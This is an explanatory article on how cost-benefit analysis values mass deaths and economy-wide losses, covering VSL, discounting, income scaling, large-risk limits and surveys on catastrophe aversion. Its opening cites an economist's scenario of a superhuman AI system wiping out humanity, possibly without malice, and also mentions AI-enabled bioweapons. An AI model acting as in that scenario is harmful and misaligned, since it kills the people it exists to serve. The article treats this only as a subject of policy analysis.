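# Putting a money value on mass-death and economy-wide AI disasters in cost-benefit analysis

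## The basic tools for pricing deaths and lost output

Cost-benefit analysis compares all the costs and benefits of a policy in money, weighting each by its probability. Governments use it to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost, mostly for ordinary hazards such as polluted air, unsafe roads and contaminated drinking water. Some economists and philosophers now apply it to disasters that artificial intelligence might cause. Stanford economist Charles Jones described two to Gilson (2026). In one, someone uses AI to engineer a virus that could kill everyone. In the other, a superhuman AI system wipes people out itself, perhaps without malice. Another kind of disaster would kill few people but disable the power grids or payment networks that a whole economy depends on.

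Cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to disasters of this size. Economists developed its standard measure of harm to life from small risks spread over many people, but here they have to apply it to single events that kill millions or billions. They measure harm to an economy separately, by the fall in output, which leaves out most of what people lose when they die. Two analysts who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore still disagree widely about how much a government should spend to prevent it.

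### What a government analysis contains

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains cost-benefit analysis on its page *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Benefits are measured by willingness to pay, which is the most people would give up to get lower risks or other improvements. Costs are the value of the resources a policy uses up, which people bear through higher taxes or, more often, higher prices. A policy passes the test if total benefits exceed total costs, though some people may still lose by it. Passing means only that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and nobody has to pay that compensation. Because the test ignores who gains and who loses, EPA treats it as one input to a decision, alongside ethics, law and practicality.

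In a regulatory impact analysis, a government agency sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule. In the United States, the general duty to write one comes from presidential orders. Ronald Reagan required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations in 1981, Bill Clinton revised the requirement in 1993, and Donald Trump extended it to more agencies in 2025, according to Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. Clinton's order covers rules with an expected effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Among the federal environmental statutes Congress has passed, only the Safe Drinking Water Act explicitly calls for a formal analysis of this kind.

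The steps are much the same for each rule, and the White House's primer for agencies, *Circular A-4, Regulatory Impact Analysis*, sets them out. Analysts choose a time horizon, identify alternative versions of the rule and work out the consequences of each. They then quantify those consequences, convert them to money, discount the future ones, consider what they could not quantify, and describe the uncertainty. A recent example is EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on a proposal to change emission rules for oil and gas wells. EPA starts from a baseline (what would happen without the change) and projects the effects from 2027 to 2050. It reports a gain in economic surplus (roughly, the net benefit to producers and consumers) and an increase in emissions, and separately discusses the provisions it did not quantify.

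To compare a rule's dollar costs with the deaths it would prevent, an agency needs a common unit. Robinson gives the example of EPA's national standard for fine particles in the air, which the agency expected to prevent 2,000 or more deaths in 2032 at a cost of about $590 million. EPA valued the benefits at over $22 billion. An official who refused to put a dollar value on those deaths would still have to accept or reject the standard, and rejecting it because of its cost would imply that preventing a death is worth less than about $295,000.

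In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) and promised to resume once its models improved. A spokesperson said that leaving a health effect out of the money totals did not mean ignoring it. Robinson replies that the omission encourages people to treat the benefits as zero, and that a wide range, say $500 million to $1 billion, is more useful than no figure. She is right about the arithmetic, because a benefit with no money value adds nothing to the total. Estimates of AI disasters are far less certain than estimates of air pollution, so the same dispute is sharper for them.

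### Pricing a small change in risk

When an agency tightens a pollution limit, nobody can tell whose death it will prevent. In its *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), EPA explains that its policies slightly lower many people's chance of an early death, and that analysts add up these small changes across the population. The sum is an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a policy lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths falls by one. The actual number might fall by none, or by two or three, but the average over many such cases would be one.

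The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death among them. In EPA's illustration, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the VSL is $10 million. This is a round number, but it is not far from the figures that US agencies use.

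The $100 in the example is what someone would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying, as people do when they buy a smoke alarm or a safer car. It is not the price of a particular person's life. A man facing certain death might give everything he owned to escape it and still have far less than $10 million to offer, while a government may spend more than that to rescue a trapped miner whose name is in the news. Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes that people sometimes take the term VSL to mean the value of a named individual's life. EPA has proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, with amounts stated per one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units, a VSL of $10 million is $10 per person for each one-in-a-million reduction. The new term doesn't change the underlying theory or data.

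The VSL is best read as an exchange rate between money and small risks of death, and it may not hold for large risks. EPA's rules typically lower a person's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million figure to a 1% risk of death and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head in the United States (about $86,000). The calculation is the same as in EPA's example, but the risk is a thousand times larger. Someone who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk would not necessarily pay $100,000 to remove the larger one, because that would leave them much less money for everything else they need.

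### Discounting

Many safety measures cost money now and prevent harm later. Analysts compare the two by discounting, which means reducing future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a discount rate of *r*, a sum that arrives in *t* years is worth that sum divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> today. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the two usual reasons for discounting: money spent on safety could have earned a return elsewhere, and people prefer to have good things sooner.

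The choice of rate matters a good deal over ten years and enormously over fifty:

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion in 10 years | Value today of $1 trillion in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820 billion | $372 billion |
| 3% | $744 billion | $228 billion |
| 7% | $508 billion | $34 billion |

All three rates come from US practice. In its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to run their analyses at both 3% and 7%. In 2023 it issued a new version with a default rate of 2%, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On January 31, 2025, President Trump directed OMB to withdraw the new version and bring back the 2003 text, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

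Analysts discount the money value of prevented deaths, as they do other costs and benefits. At a 7% discount rate, preventing a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today. A programme that prevented $1 billion of expected harm every year, indefinitely, would be worth $50 billion today at 2% and about $14 billion at 7%. A government using the higher rate could therefore reject a programme that a government using the lower rate could easily justify, even if both agreed about the danger.

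### Harm to people and harm to output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. The lost-output approach values a disaster by the fall in GDP it causes. This suits a long blackout or a failure of the banking system, where most people survive but cannot work, trade or get paid, but it is a poor way to value mass death. The average American accounts for about $86,000 of output a year, so even forty years of lost output, undiscounted, come to about $3.4 million, roughly a third of the $10 million in EPA's example. A retired person's death barely lowers GDP, whereas EPA's standing advice is to use the same VSL regardless of age or income.

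When a disaster both kills people and reduces output, valuing each harm separately and adding the results can count the same loss twice. Suppose a disaster kills a forty-year-old engineer. GDP falls by what she would have produced, but her willingness to pay for a lower risk of dying already reflected the income she expected to earn and enjoy. An analyst who adds her lost earnings to the VSL therefore counts that income twice. The overlap is only partial, because she probably didn't consider the taxes she would have paid for other people's benefit. Nor does anyone's VSL include the losses of survivors who are left without work when the same disaster closes ports. A careful analyst values the deaths with the VSL and then adds mainly the output that survivors lose.

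### Three example events

Three hypothetical disasters make it easier to compare the methods.

Event A kills 1 million Americans. For scale, Shulman and Thornley cite more than 1.2 million confirmed US deaths from Covid-19.

Event B kills few people but cuts US output by 5% for a year. Using Gilson's figure, 1% of US GDP is a little over $310 billion, so the loss is about $1.55 trillion. Jones estimates that lockdowns and other public health measures cost the country around 4% of GDP at the height of the pandemic, so the loss from Event B is somewhat larger.

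Event C kills 5 billion people worldwide, the threshold at which Shulman and Thornley call an event a global catastrophe. A global catastrophe differs from an existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Event C would leave more than 3 billion people alive, and they might eventually rebuild.

In this example, Events A and B each have a probability of 0.1% a year, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and not as an estimate of any real danger. Each event then has about a 1% chance of happening over a decade and 9.5% over a century. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year from Event A and about $1.55 billion of lost output a year from Event B. A safety measure that halved each probability to 0.05%, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points (pp), would prevent 500 expected deaths and about $775 million of expected lost output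 each year.

Spread over some 330 million Americans, Event A adds about 1 in 330,000 to each person's yearly risk of dying. Analysts can apply the VSL to a disaster this large because the added risk to each person is so small, smaller than the risk in EPA's example. In this calculation, Event A is equivalent to a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year in separate accidents. But Event A kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000, and a million people at once in the remaining year. Economists disagree about whether deaths should count for more when they happen together. Any extra weight per death for this reason is called a catastrophe-aversion premium.

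Event C has no assigned probability. Nothing like it has happened, so Shulman and Thornley cannot use past frequencies and rely mainly on other people's published estimates. They reason that, with a world population below 9 billion and everyone equally exposed, each person would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying if the event occurred. A policy that lowered the probability of Event C by 0.1 percentage points would therefore lower each person's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800. This is still a small risk by EPA's standards, even though the event would kill more than half of humanity.

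To value deaths, economists study the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs and survey people about what they would pay to avoid risks, including the risk of many deaths at once. To value damage to an economy, they use recorded losses from past failures and models of how a disruption spreads. Regulators' practice is a guide to what governments do when they have no reliable number.

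## What wage studies and surveys say a small risk of death is worth

People can't directly buy a 1-in-100,000 cut in their risk of dying, so economists estimate its value from people's behaviour (revealed preference) or from surveys (stated preference). US agencies rely mostly on wage studies, a form of revealed preference, while European governments rely more on surveys.

### Wage premiums for dangerous jobs

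Employers generally have to pay more to fill a dangerous job than a safe one that is otherwise the same. Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one kills an extra 1 worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,400 a year more. Ten thousand people in the riskier job together earn an extra $14 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year because of the extra risk, so the VSL is $14 million. Real jobs differ in many ways besides risk, so economists use data on many workers to estimate how much of the difference in pay goes with the difference in risk, after allowing for age, schooling, region and so on.

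Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published one of the first studies of this kind in 1976. They took about 900 American men in risky occupations from a 1967 government survey and used life insurers' records to find how many more deaths than normal occurred in each occupation. The extra risk averaged about 1 in 1,000 a year. Men earned roughly $200 a year more for a risk of that size, which gives a VSL of about $200,000 in 1967 money, or around $2 million today.

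That is far below the figures US agencies now use, and the sample is probably one reason. Men who take jobs with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death are likely to mind danger less than most people, or to need the money more. Later studies covered ordinary workers with risks nearer 1 in 10,000 and mostly found higher values. The insurers' records, which showed a higher risk for bartenders than for firefighters, were also a poor measure of danger at work because they counted every extra death in an occupation, including deaths caused by how its members lived.

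Better data on workplace deaths don't remove all the problems. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, noisy or likely to cause injury, so attributing the whole pay premium to the risk of death will overstate the VSL. Workers who underestimate a danger, or who have no other job to go to, will accept too little extra pay for bearing it. Journals may also prefer studies that find a large, clear effect. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) report in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that US estimates corrected for this bias broadly agree with those the agencies use.

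Agencies deal with differences between estimates by pooling studies. EPA bases its default value on 26 studies, made up of 21 wage studies and 5 surveys. Its first guidance, in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars.

All of the wage evidence comes from working-age people who face accidents that kill a few workers at a time. Economists can infer something from a roofer's pay about how he values the risk of a fall, but not whether he would pay more to avoid an equal risk of dying along with everyone he knows.

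### Asking people what they would pay

Surveys can cover parents, retired people and others without dangerous jobs. They can also cover hazards that wages don't reflect, such as contaminated land. Anna Alberini and colleagues surveyed residents of four Italian cities with badly polluted industrial sites. Respondents chose between hypothetical clean-up programmes that differed in the deaths they would prevent, when the benefits would begin, how long they would last and what each household would pay. The researchers could then calculate from these choices how much people would pay for a given reduction in risk.

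*Policies to clean up toxic industrial contaminated sites of Gela and Priolo* uses that survey's baseline value of €5.8 million for preventing a death, and a higher value of €6.3 million for a programme covering a million people (both in 2009 prices). Some respondents were probably paying for other people's safety too, since those thinking only of their own would have no reason to pay more when more people benefited. Delaying the benefit by twenty years had a much larger effect, cutting the value by more than three-quarters.

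Survey respondents don't have to hand over any money, and they tend to promise more than they would really pay. A bigger problem for rare disasters is that many respondents offer about the same amount whatever the size of the risk reduction. Someone who would pay $200 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of $2 million, but if she would also pay only $200 to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000, her VSL falls to $400,000. The result then depends largely on which risk reduction the researcher asks about. People already struggle to tell 1 in 10,000 from 5 in 10,000, and the probabilities of catastrophes may be smaller still.

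HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, says that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent and that officials should use them only when they lack robust data on behaviour. Yet the government's value for a year of healthy life comes from surveys. So does a European Commission VSL of €2.1 million in 2009 prices, which the Gela and Priolo study describes as probably too low. The Italian survey's baseline VSL is nearly three times as high. Since both figures come from surveys, the choice between surveys and wage studies can't explain all the disagreement.

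### Current official values

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the department's method for updating its value of a statistical life (VSL) for inflation and income growth. The figure was $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, and the latest, effective March 20, 2026, is $14.2 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also updates its value each year, and Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central figure almost identical to Transportation's. EPA still states its default in 2006 dollars. That is roughly $11.7 million in recent dollars, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), though EPA no longer applies it to fine particles and ozone.

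British officials call their equivalent the value of a prevented fatality. The Green Book defines it but leaves the number to the Department for Transport. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives the value for a road death in Great Britain. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publishes its own value in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*.

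| Body | Value per death prevented | Price year |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| Kearsley, for HHS | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 |
| EPA | $7.4 million | 2006 |
| Transport Scotland, for road deaths in Great Britain | £2.41 million | 2023 |
| HSE, for deaths at work | £2.26 million | 2025 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the British road figure is about $3.1 million, less than a quarter of the U.S. Department of Transportation's figure. Higher American incomes explain some of the gap, and the use of different kinds of study probably explains some of the rest. The British totals also include more than willingness to pay. HSE's figure consists of £1.69 million for the loss of life itself and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost income, recruitment and health care.

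The two American departments draw on much the same research, so the close match between their values is only limited evidence that the values are right. HHS's range is a better guide to the uncertainty. It runs from $6.6 million to $21.5 million per death, a more than threefold difference, and a safety measure could easily fail a cost-benefit test at the low value and pass it at the high one.

HHS also assumes that the VSL will grow by about 1.1% a year after inflation, in line with expected growth in real earnings, and reach $15.6 million by 2035. This growth partly offsets discounting. At a 3% discount rate, the present value of preventing a death falls by about 1.8% for each year of delay, compared with about 2.9% if the VSL stayed constant.

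### Age and the value of a life-year

A single VSL gives the same weight to the death of a child and the death of a ninety-year-old. Some analysts prefer to count the years of life a policy saves, which requires a value per life-year. HHS calculates one by dividing its VSL of $14.1 million by the remaining life expectancy of a forty-year-old, with later years discounted. A forty-year-old American has 40.7 years left on average. Discounted at 3% a year, these count as 23.1 years, so each is worth about $611,000. At 7%, they count as 13.7 years, and the value of each rises to $1.03 million.

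Using HHS's 3% figures, preventing the death of a woman who would otherwise live nine more years is worth about $4.8 million, roughly a third of the VSL. The same method gives about $18 million for a child with seventy-five years ahead. A higher discount rate normally reduces the value of future benefits, but here it raises the woman's figure to about $6.7 million because HHS divides the same VSL among fewer discounted years. The increase comes from the method and doesn't reflect how much she wants to live.

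The method also assumes that a year of life is worth the same at any age, so the value of a person's remaining life falls steadily as she gets older. Behavioral evidence fits this assumption poorly. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, notes that the VSL rises in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then declines. One reason may be that young adults have many years to live but little money to spend on safety.

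US guidance in the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age but to consider presenting life-year values as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the VSL for people under eighteen at twice the adult figure. The Commission withdrew this policy on February 24, 2026, partly because it feared that courts would strike down rules based on the policy, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

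A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also accounts for health, so a year of serious illness counts as less than a full year. The British government values one QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to a Treasury minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). HHS's figure at a 3% discount rate is $726,000, several times as much. The body that decides which treatments Britain's National Health Service should buy was using a lower value, £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in most cases, in 2025, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). This is partly because a health service with a fixed budget has to consider what else its money could buy, as well as what patients would pay.

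In a pandemic whose victims each had about nine years left to live, a million deaths would come to $4.8 trillion by HHS's life-year method and $14.1 trillion by its VSL. The gap would be much smaller for an engineered virus that killed people of all ages.

### Scaling the VSL for poorer countries

A global disaster would kill people in countries where economists have never measured the VSL. The usual solution is to start from the American figure and adjust it for income:

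*V*<sub>country</sub> = *V*<sub>US</sub> × (*I*<sub>country</sub> / *I*<sub>US</sub>)<sup>*E*</sup>

Here *V* is the VSL, *I* is average income and *E* is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly the VSL responds to income. If *E* is 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere. If *E* is 1.5, a country with a tenth of American income has a VSL about 1/32 of the American one.

Pega and colleagues used this formula for 182 countries. Their American VSL was 13.4 million international dollars (which adjust for price differences between countries), or 156 times average income. With an elasticity of 1, they got a global average of 3.76 million, with 10.29 million in high-income countries and 0.36 million in low-income ones. When they raised the elasticity to 1.5 for low-income countries, the VSL in those countries fell to 0.06 million. The case for a higher elasticity is that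 people who spend most of their income on food and shelter can't give up as large a share of it for safety. At a VSL of 0.36 million, an average person in a low-income country would pay 1.56% of a year's income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. At 0.06 million, they would pay only 0.27%.

There is too little data to tell which elasticity is right. Only 17 VSL studies, covering about 22,000 people, come from low- and lower-middle-income countries. Pega and colleagues describe their estimates as interim and say that nobody should cite them as the World Health Organization's recommended method.

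For Event C, which kills 5 billion people, the adjustment changes the value of each one-in-a-million reduction in probability by a factor of about 3.5. Each such reduction is worth about 19 billion international dollars using the global average VSL, and about 67 billion using the American VSL for every death.

Many people will find it repugnant to value a death in a poor country at a thirtieth of a death in a rich one. The usual defence is that the VSL measures what people would give up for safety, and that a poor country shouldn't have to buy more safety than its people want when they need the money for other things. This argument is reasonable when the people who benefit also pay, but much weaker when a rich country, or a company based in one, creates a risk that people elsewhere bear.

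Governments do not scale the VSL by income within their own countries. US agencies use one average VSL for everyone, and Viscusi points out that this already favours the poor, because the average is 1.9 times what the income of a worker at the tenth percentile would imply. For some policies, the British Treasury goes further and gives extra weight to money that goes to poorer groups. The weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. An analyst who scaled the VSL between countries with an elasticity of 1 and then applied that weight would count deaths in poor countries more heavily than deaths in rich ones, by a factor of nearly three where incomes differ thirtyfold.

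### Why the VSL fails for large risks

Let *w* be a person's lifetime wealth, *u*(*w*) her utility (roughly, her wellbeing) if she lives, and *p* her risk of dying. If we set the utility of being dead at zero and assume she doesn't care about leaving money to anyone, her expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u*(*w*), the chance that she lives multiplied by her utility if she does.

Now reduce her risk by a tiny amount, Δ*p*. Her expected utility rises by *u*(*w*)Δ*p*. If she pays a small sum Δ*w* for this, her expected utility falls by (1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*)Δ*w*, where *u*′(*w*) is the extra utility she gets from one more unit of wealth. The most she would pay is the sum that makes the gain and the loss equal. Dividing that sum by the change in risk gives

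VSL = Δ*w* / Δ*p* = *u*(*w*) / ((1 − *p*)*u*′(*w*))

In this formula, the VSL is the value a person places on being alive divided by the value she places on an extra dollar, which counts only if she survives to spend it. Richer people have a higher VSL because they have more to lose by dying and miss each dollar less. Someone already in great danger also has a higher VSL, because she is less likely to live to spend the money. At a 50% risk of death, the formula gives twice the VSL it gives at almost no risk.

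Suppose that *u*(*w*) = 6 − 1/*w* and that lifetime wealth is 1. Then *u*(*w*) is 5 and *u*′(*w*) is 1, so with a negligible initial risk the VSL is five times lifetime wealth. This ratio is realistic, since a VSL of $14.2 million would correspond to lifetime wealth of $2.84 million, or about 33 years of US output per head.

The most she would pay to remove a large risk is the amount *x* that makes her life without the risk, but with less money, as good as her life with the risk and all her money. This means 6 − 1/(1 − *x*) = 5(1 − *p*), so *x* = 5*p*/(1 + 5*p*). A similar equation gives the smallest payment she would accept to take on a risk she doesn't already face. All amounts in the table are multiples of her lifetime wealth.

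| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.71 | No amount is enough |

At the risk levels in wage studies, the three methods agree, and at 1% they are still close. At 10%, multiplying the risk by the VSL gives half her lifetime wealth, but she would pay only a third. At 50%, multiplication gives two and a half times her lifetime wealth, which is more than she could pay. Each sum she gives up makes the next more painful to lose, but the VSL is a rate for small risks and doesn't account for this.

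When the payment is for accepting a risk, multiplying the risk by the VSL errs in the opposite direction and gives too low a figure. Her utility stays below 6 however rich she becomes, so if she accepts a one-in-six risk of death, her expected utility will be below five-sixths of 6, or 5. She already has 5, so no payment would compensate her for a risk of one in six or more. An analyst who multiplied a 20% risk by the VSL would conclude that a payment equal to her lifetime wealth was fair.

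The one-in-six limit depends on the utility function. With *u*(*w*) = 5 + ln *w* instead, the VSL at a wealth of 1 is still 5, but utility rises without bound as wealth grows. A person with this function would pay 0.92 of her wealth to remove a 50% risk of death, and would accept the same risk for about 147 times her wealth. She and the person with the earlier function would make nearly identical choices about smoke alarms and dangerous jobs, so studies of small risks could not distinguish them. Even a perfect estimate of the VSL would therefore leave the value of a large risk unknown. The Treasury's guidance places a similar limit on its values, which are not for use in emergencies or rescues, where someone may face a high chance of death.

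### Event A and the whole population

Event A kills a million Americans. At Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, the harm is $14.2 trillion, a little under half of annual GDP. With HHS's range, it is between $6.6 trillion and $21.5 trillion. Event A has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $14.2 billion a year, and a measure that halved the chance would be worth $7.1 billion a year. The expected loss of output from Event B is about $1.55 billion a year.

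If 330 million people split $14.2 billion equally, each would pay $43 to eliminate a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 330,000. People regularly make such purchases. The $14.2 trillion is a step in the arithmetic, and using it doesn't require believing that the country would give up half its yearly output to stop an Event A that was certain to happen.

The same caution applies much more strongly to a disaster that killed every American. At the 2021 VSL of $11.8 million, 330 million deaths would be valued at about $3.9 quadrillion ($3,900 trillion), or more than 120 years of US GDP at its current level. At the latest VSL, the total is $4.7 quadrillion, or about 150 years of GDP.

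The $4.7 quadrillion figure is useful for valuing small changes in risk. If a policy lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million, it would be worth a millionth of that, $4.7 billion, or $14.20 per person. But Americans couldn't pay $4.7 quadrillion to escape certain death, because they don't have that much. In the example with *u*(*w*) = 6 − 1/*w*, a person facing certain death would give up five-sixths of her lifetime wealth, about $2.4 million. For the whole population that is roughly $780 trillion, a sixth of the $4.7 quadrillion, and most of it would be future earnings that nobody could spend today.

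The harm from the disaster could also exceed $4.7 quadrillion. That figure leaves out people in other countries and any concern for future generations, and it doesn't measure what people would demand for accepting a large chance of the disaster, which might be more than anyone could offer. Most estimates of catastrophic risk concern smaller probabilities. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Multiplying a risk of that size by the VSL gives a figure 5% higher than the person in the table would pay to remove it, an error much smaller than the uncertainty in the VSL itself.

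## Surveys and experiments on deaths that happen all at once

Under the VSL, Event A's small yearly chance of a million deaths counts the same as 1,000 separate deaths a year. Since the early 1980s, researchers have asked students, rail passengers, officials and national samples to choose between smaller versions of these two risks. Most respondents did not want extra money spent because the deaths would come together, and many preferred to prevent the separate deaths. Writers on risk have often assumed that the public would want more spent on the single disaster.

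### One disaster or many accidents

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare hazards with the same expected number of deaths but different chances of many people dying at once. Suppose one hazard kills exactly one person every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000. A person who prefers the first is catastrophe-averse, and a person who prefers the second is catastrophe-accepting. Public preferences would support a catastrophe-aversion premium only if most people were catastrophe-averse.

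Either attitude can be sensible. The US president and vice president travel separately because losing both at once would be much worse for the country than losing one. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an opposite example in 1968. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has the same chance of dying however the family splits up. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, since that nearly removes the chance that some will be left to grieve for the others.

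Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen point to acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed. In one of the clearest, from 1984, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person or the number that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. In a study of road safety, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found the same preference among the Swedish public. But among Swedish public administrators, about 40% favoured preventing large accidents, about 40% favoured preventing small ones, and the rest had no preference.

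Some of the 13 results are weak evidence. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease, with too little serum to protect them all. Sharing the serum equally would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5% and leave the southerners at 15%. Both options lead to ten expected deaths, and all but one of the participants chose to share. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because sharing makes the number of deaths slightly less predictable, but the standard deviation only rises from 2.96 deaths to 3.00. Participants also nearly always chose the option they thought fairer, so they were almost certainly choosing on fairness and not considering whether the deaths would happen together.

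The evidence for aversion is no stronger. In a British pilot study, 100 of 118 people said they would sacrifice one person to save 99 others rather than let each of the 100 face a separate 1% risk of death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the separate risks. Another of the three results comes from only 22 senior French officials, whose responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers. The third concerns nuclear accidents, which differ from car crashes in more than the number of deaths.

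Survey answers also depend on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the programmes were described by lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, but when they were described by deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later gave people both counts, and 43% chose the certain outcome. A researcher who describes a disaster by its death toll will therefore tend to find more acceptance of gambles than one who describes the people a policy would save.

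### Rail passengers and large accidents

Britain has the most direct evidence, because its railways had to decide how much to spend on preventing crashes. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how British Rail settled on two values in 1994. For accidents such as a fall from a platform, it used the road figure of about £715,000 per death. For risks that affected many people, or that passengers could do little about, it used £2 million, 2.8 times as much. The railway based the multiplier on expert judgement and had not asked passengers.

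After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground asked travellers whether many deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Over time, about half of all Underground deaths could be expected to come in accidents that killed ten or more people. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reports the results. The researchers held 30 discussion groups with people who used both the Underground and cars, and had each person answer alone. Of 222 people, 67% disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 20% agreed. Asked to choose between two safety schemes that would prevent the same number of deaths at the same cost, 46% preferred to prevent small accidents, 23% preferred to prevent large ones, and 31% thought the schemes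 equally good.

Some participants doubted that spending money could do much to prevent large accidents, because they thought the causes were so hard to predict. They were told to assume that both schemes would work, but they may not have believed it. Part of the preference for preventing small accidents may therefore reflect doubts about whether large ones can be prevented, rather than a view about the value of lives.

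The researchers also asked how many deaths each scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. From the average answer, they calculated that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided that this way of averaging was wrong. If half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the group has no overall preference, yet the average of the ratios 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which implies that it prefers A. With a method that avoids this problem, the ratio for large accidents fell to 0.79.

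The correction also changed the study's other main finding. Jones-Lee and Loomes had concluded that people valued Underground safety well above road safety, and that the difference came entirely from control, voluntariness and responsibility. The corrected ratio of the two values is 1.16, down from 1.51, which Jones-Lee and Spackman treat as effectively no difference.

In a 1998 survey of 130 people, 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy news coverage. Researchers then surveyed 150 people in the London commuter area, and 23% held this view. The rail industry dropped its higher value for large accidents in 2003.

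The largest surveys, from 2006, covered 1,033 people interviewed at home and 1,957 online. Respondents compared various deaths with the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) gives the full account.

| Death prevented | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger, large collision after a signal failure | 1.18 |
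| Adult passenger, large accident with a fire in a tunnel | 1.11 |
| Adult passenger who trips and falls from a platform while behaving responsibly | 0.86 |
| Child trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.70 |
| Adult trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.41 |
| Drunk adult passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

These people did put a premium on deaths in large accidents, but it was only 11% to 18%, far below British Rail's 180%. Blame had a much bigger effect. They valued a drunk passenger's death at about two-fifths that of a sober passenger who fell from the same platform.

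### Dread, control and the cancer premium

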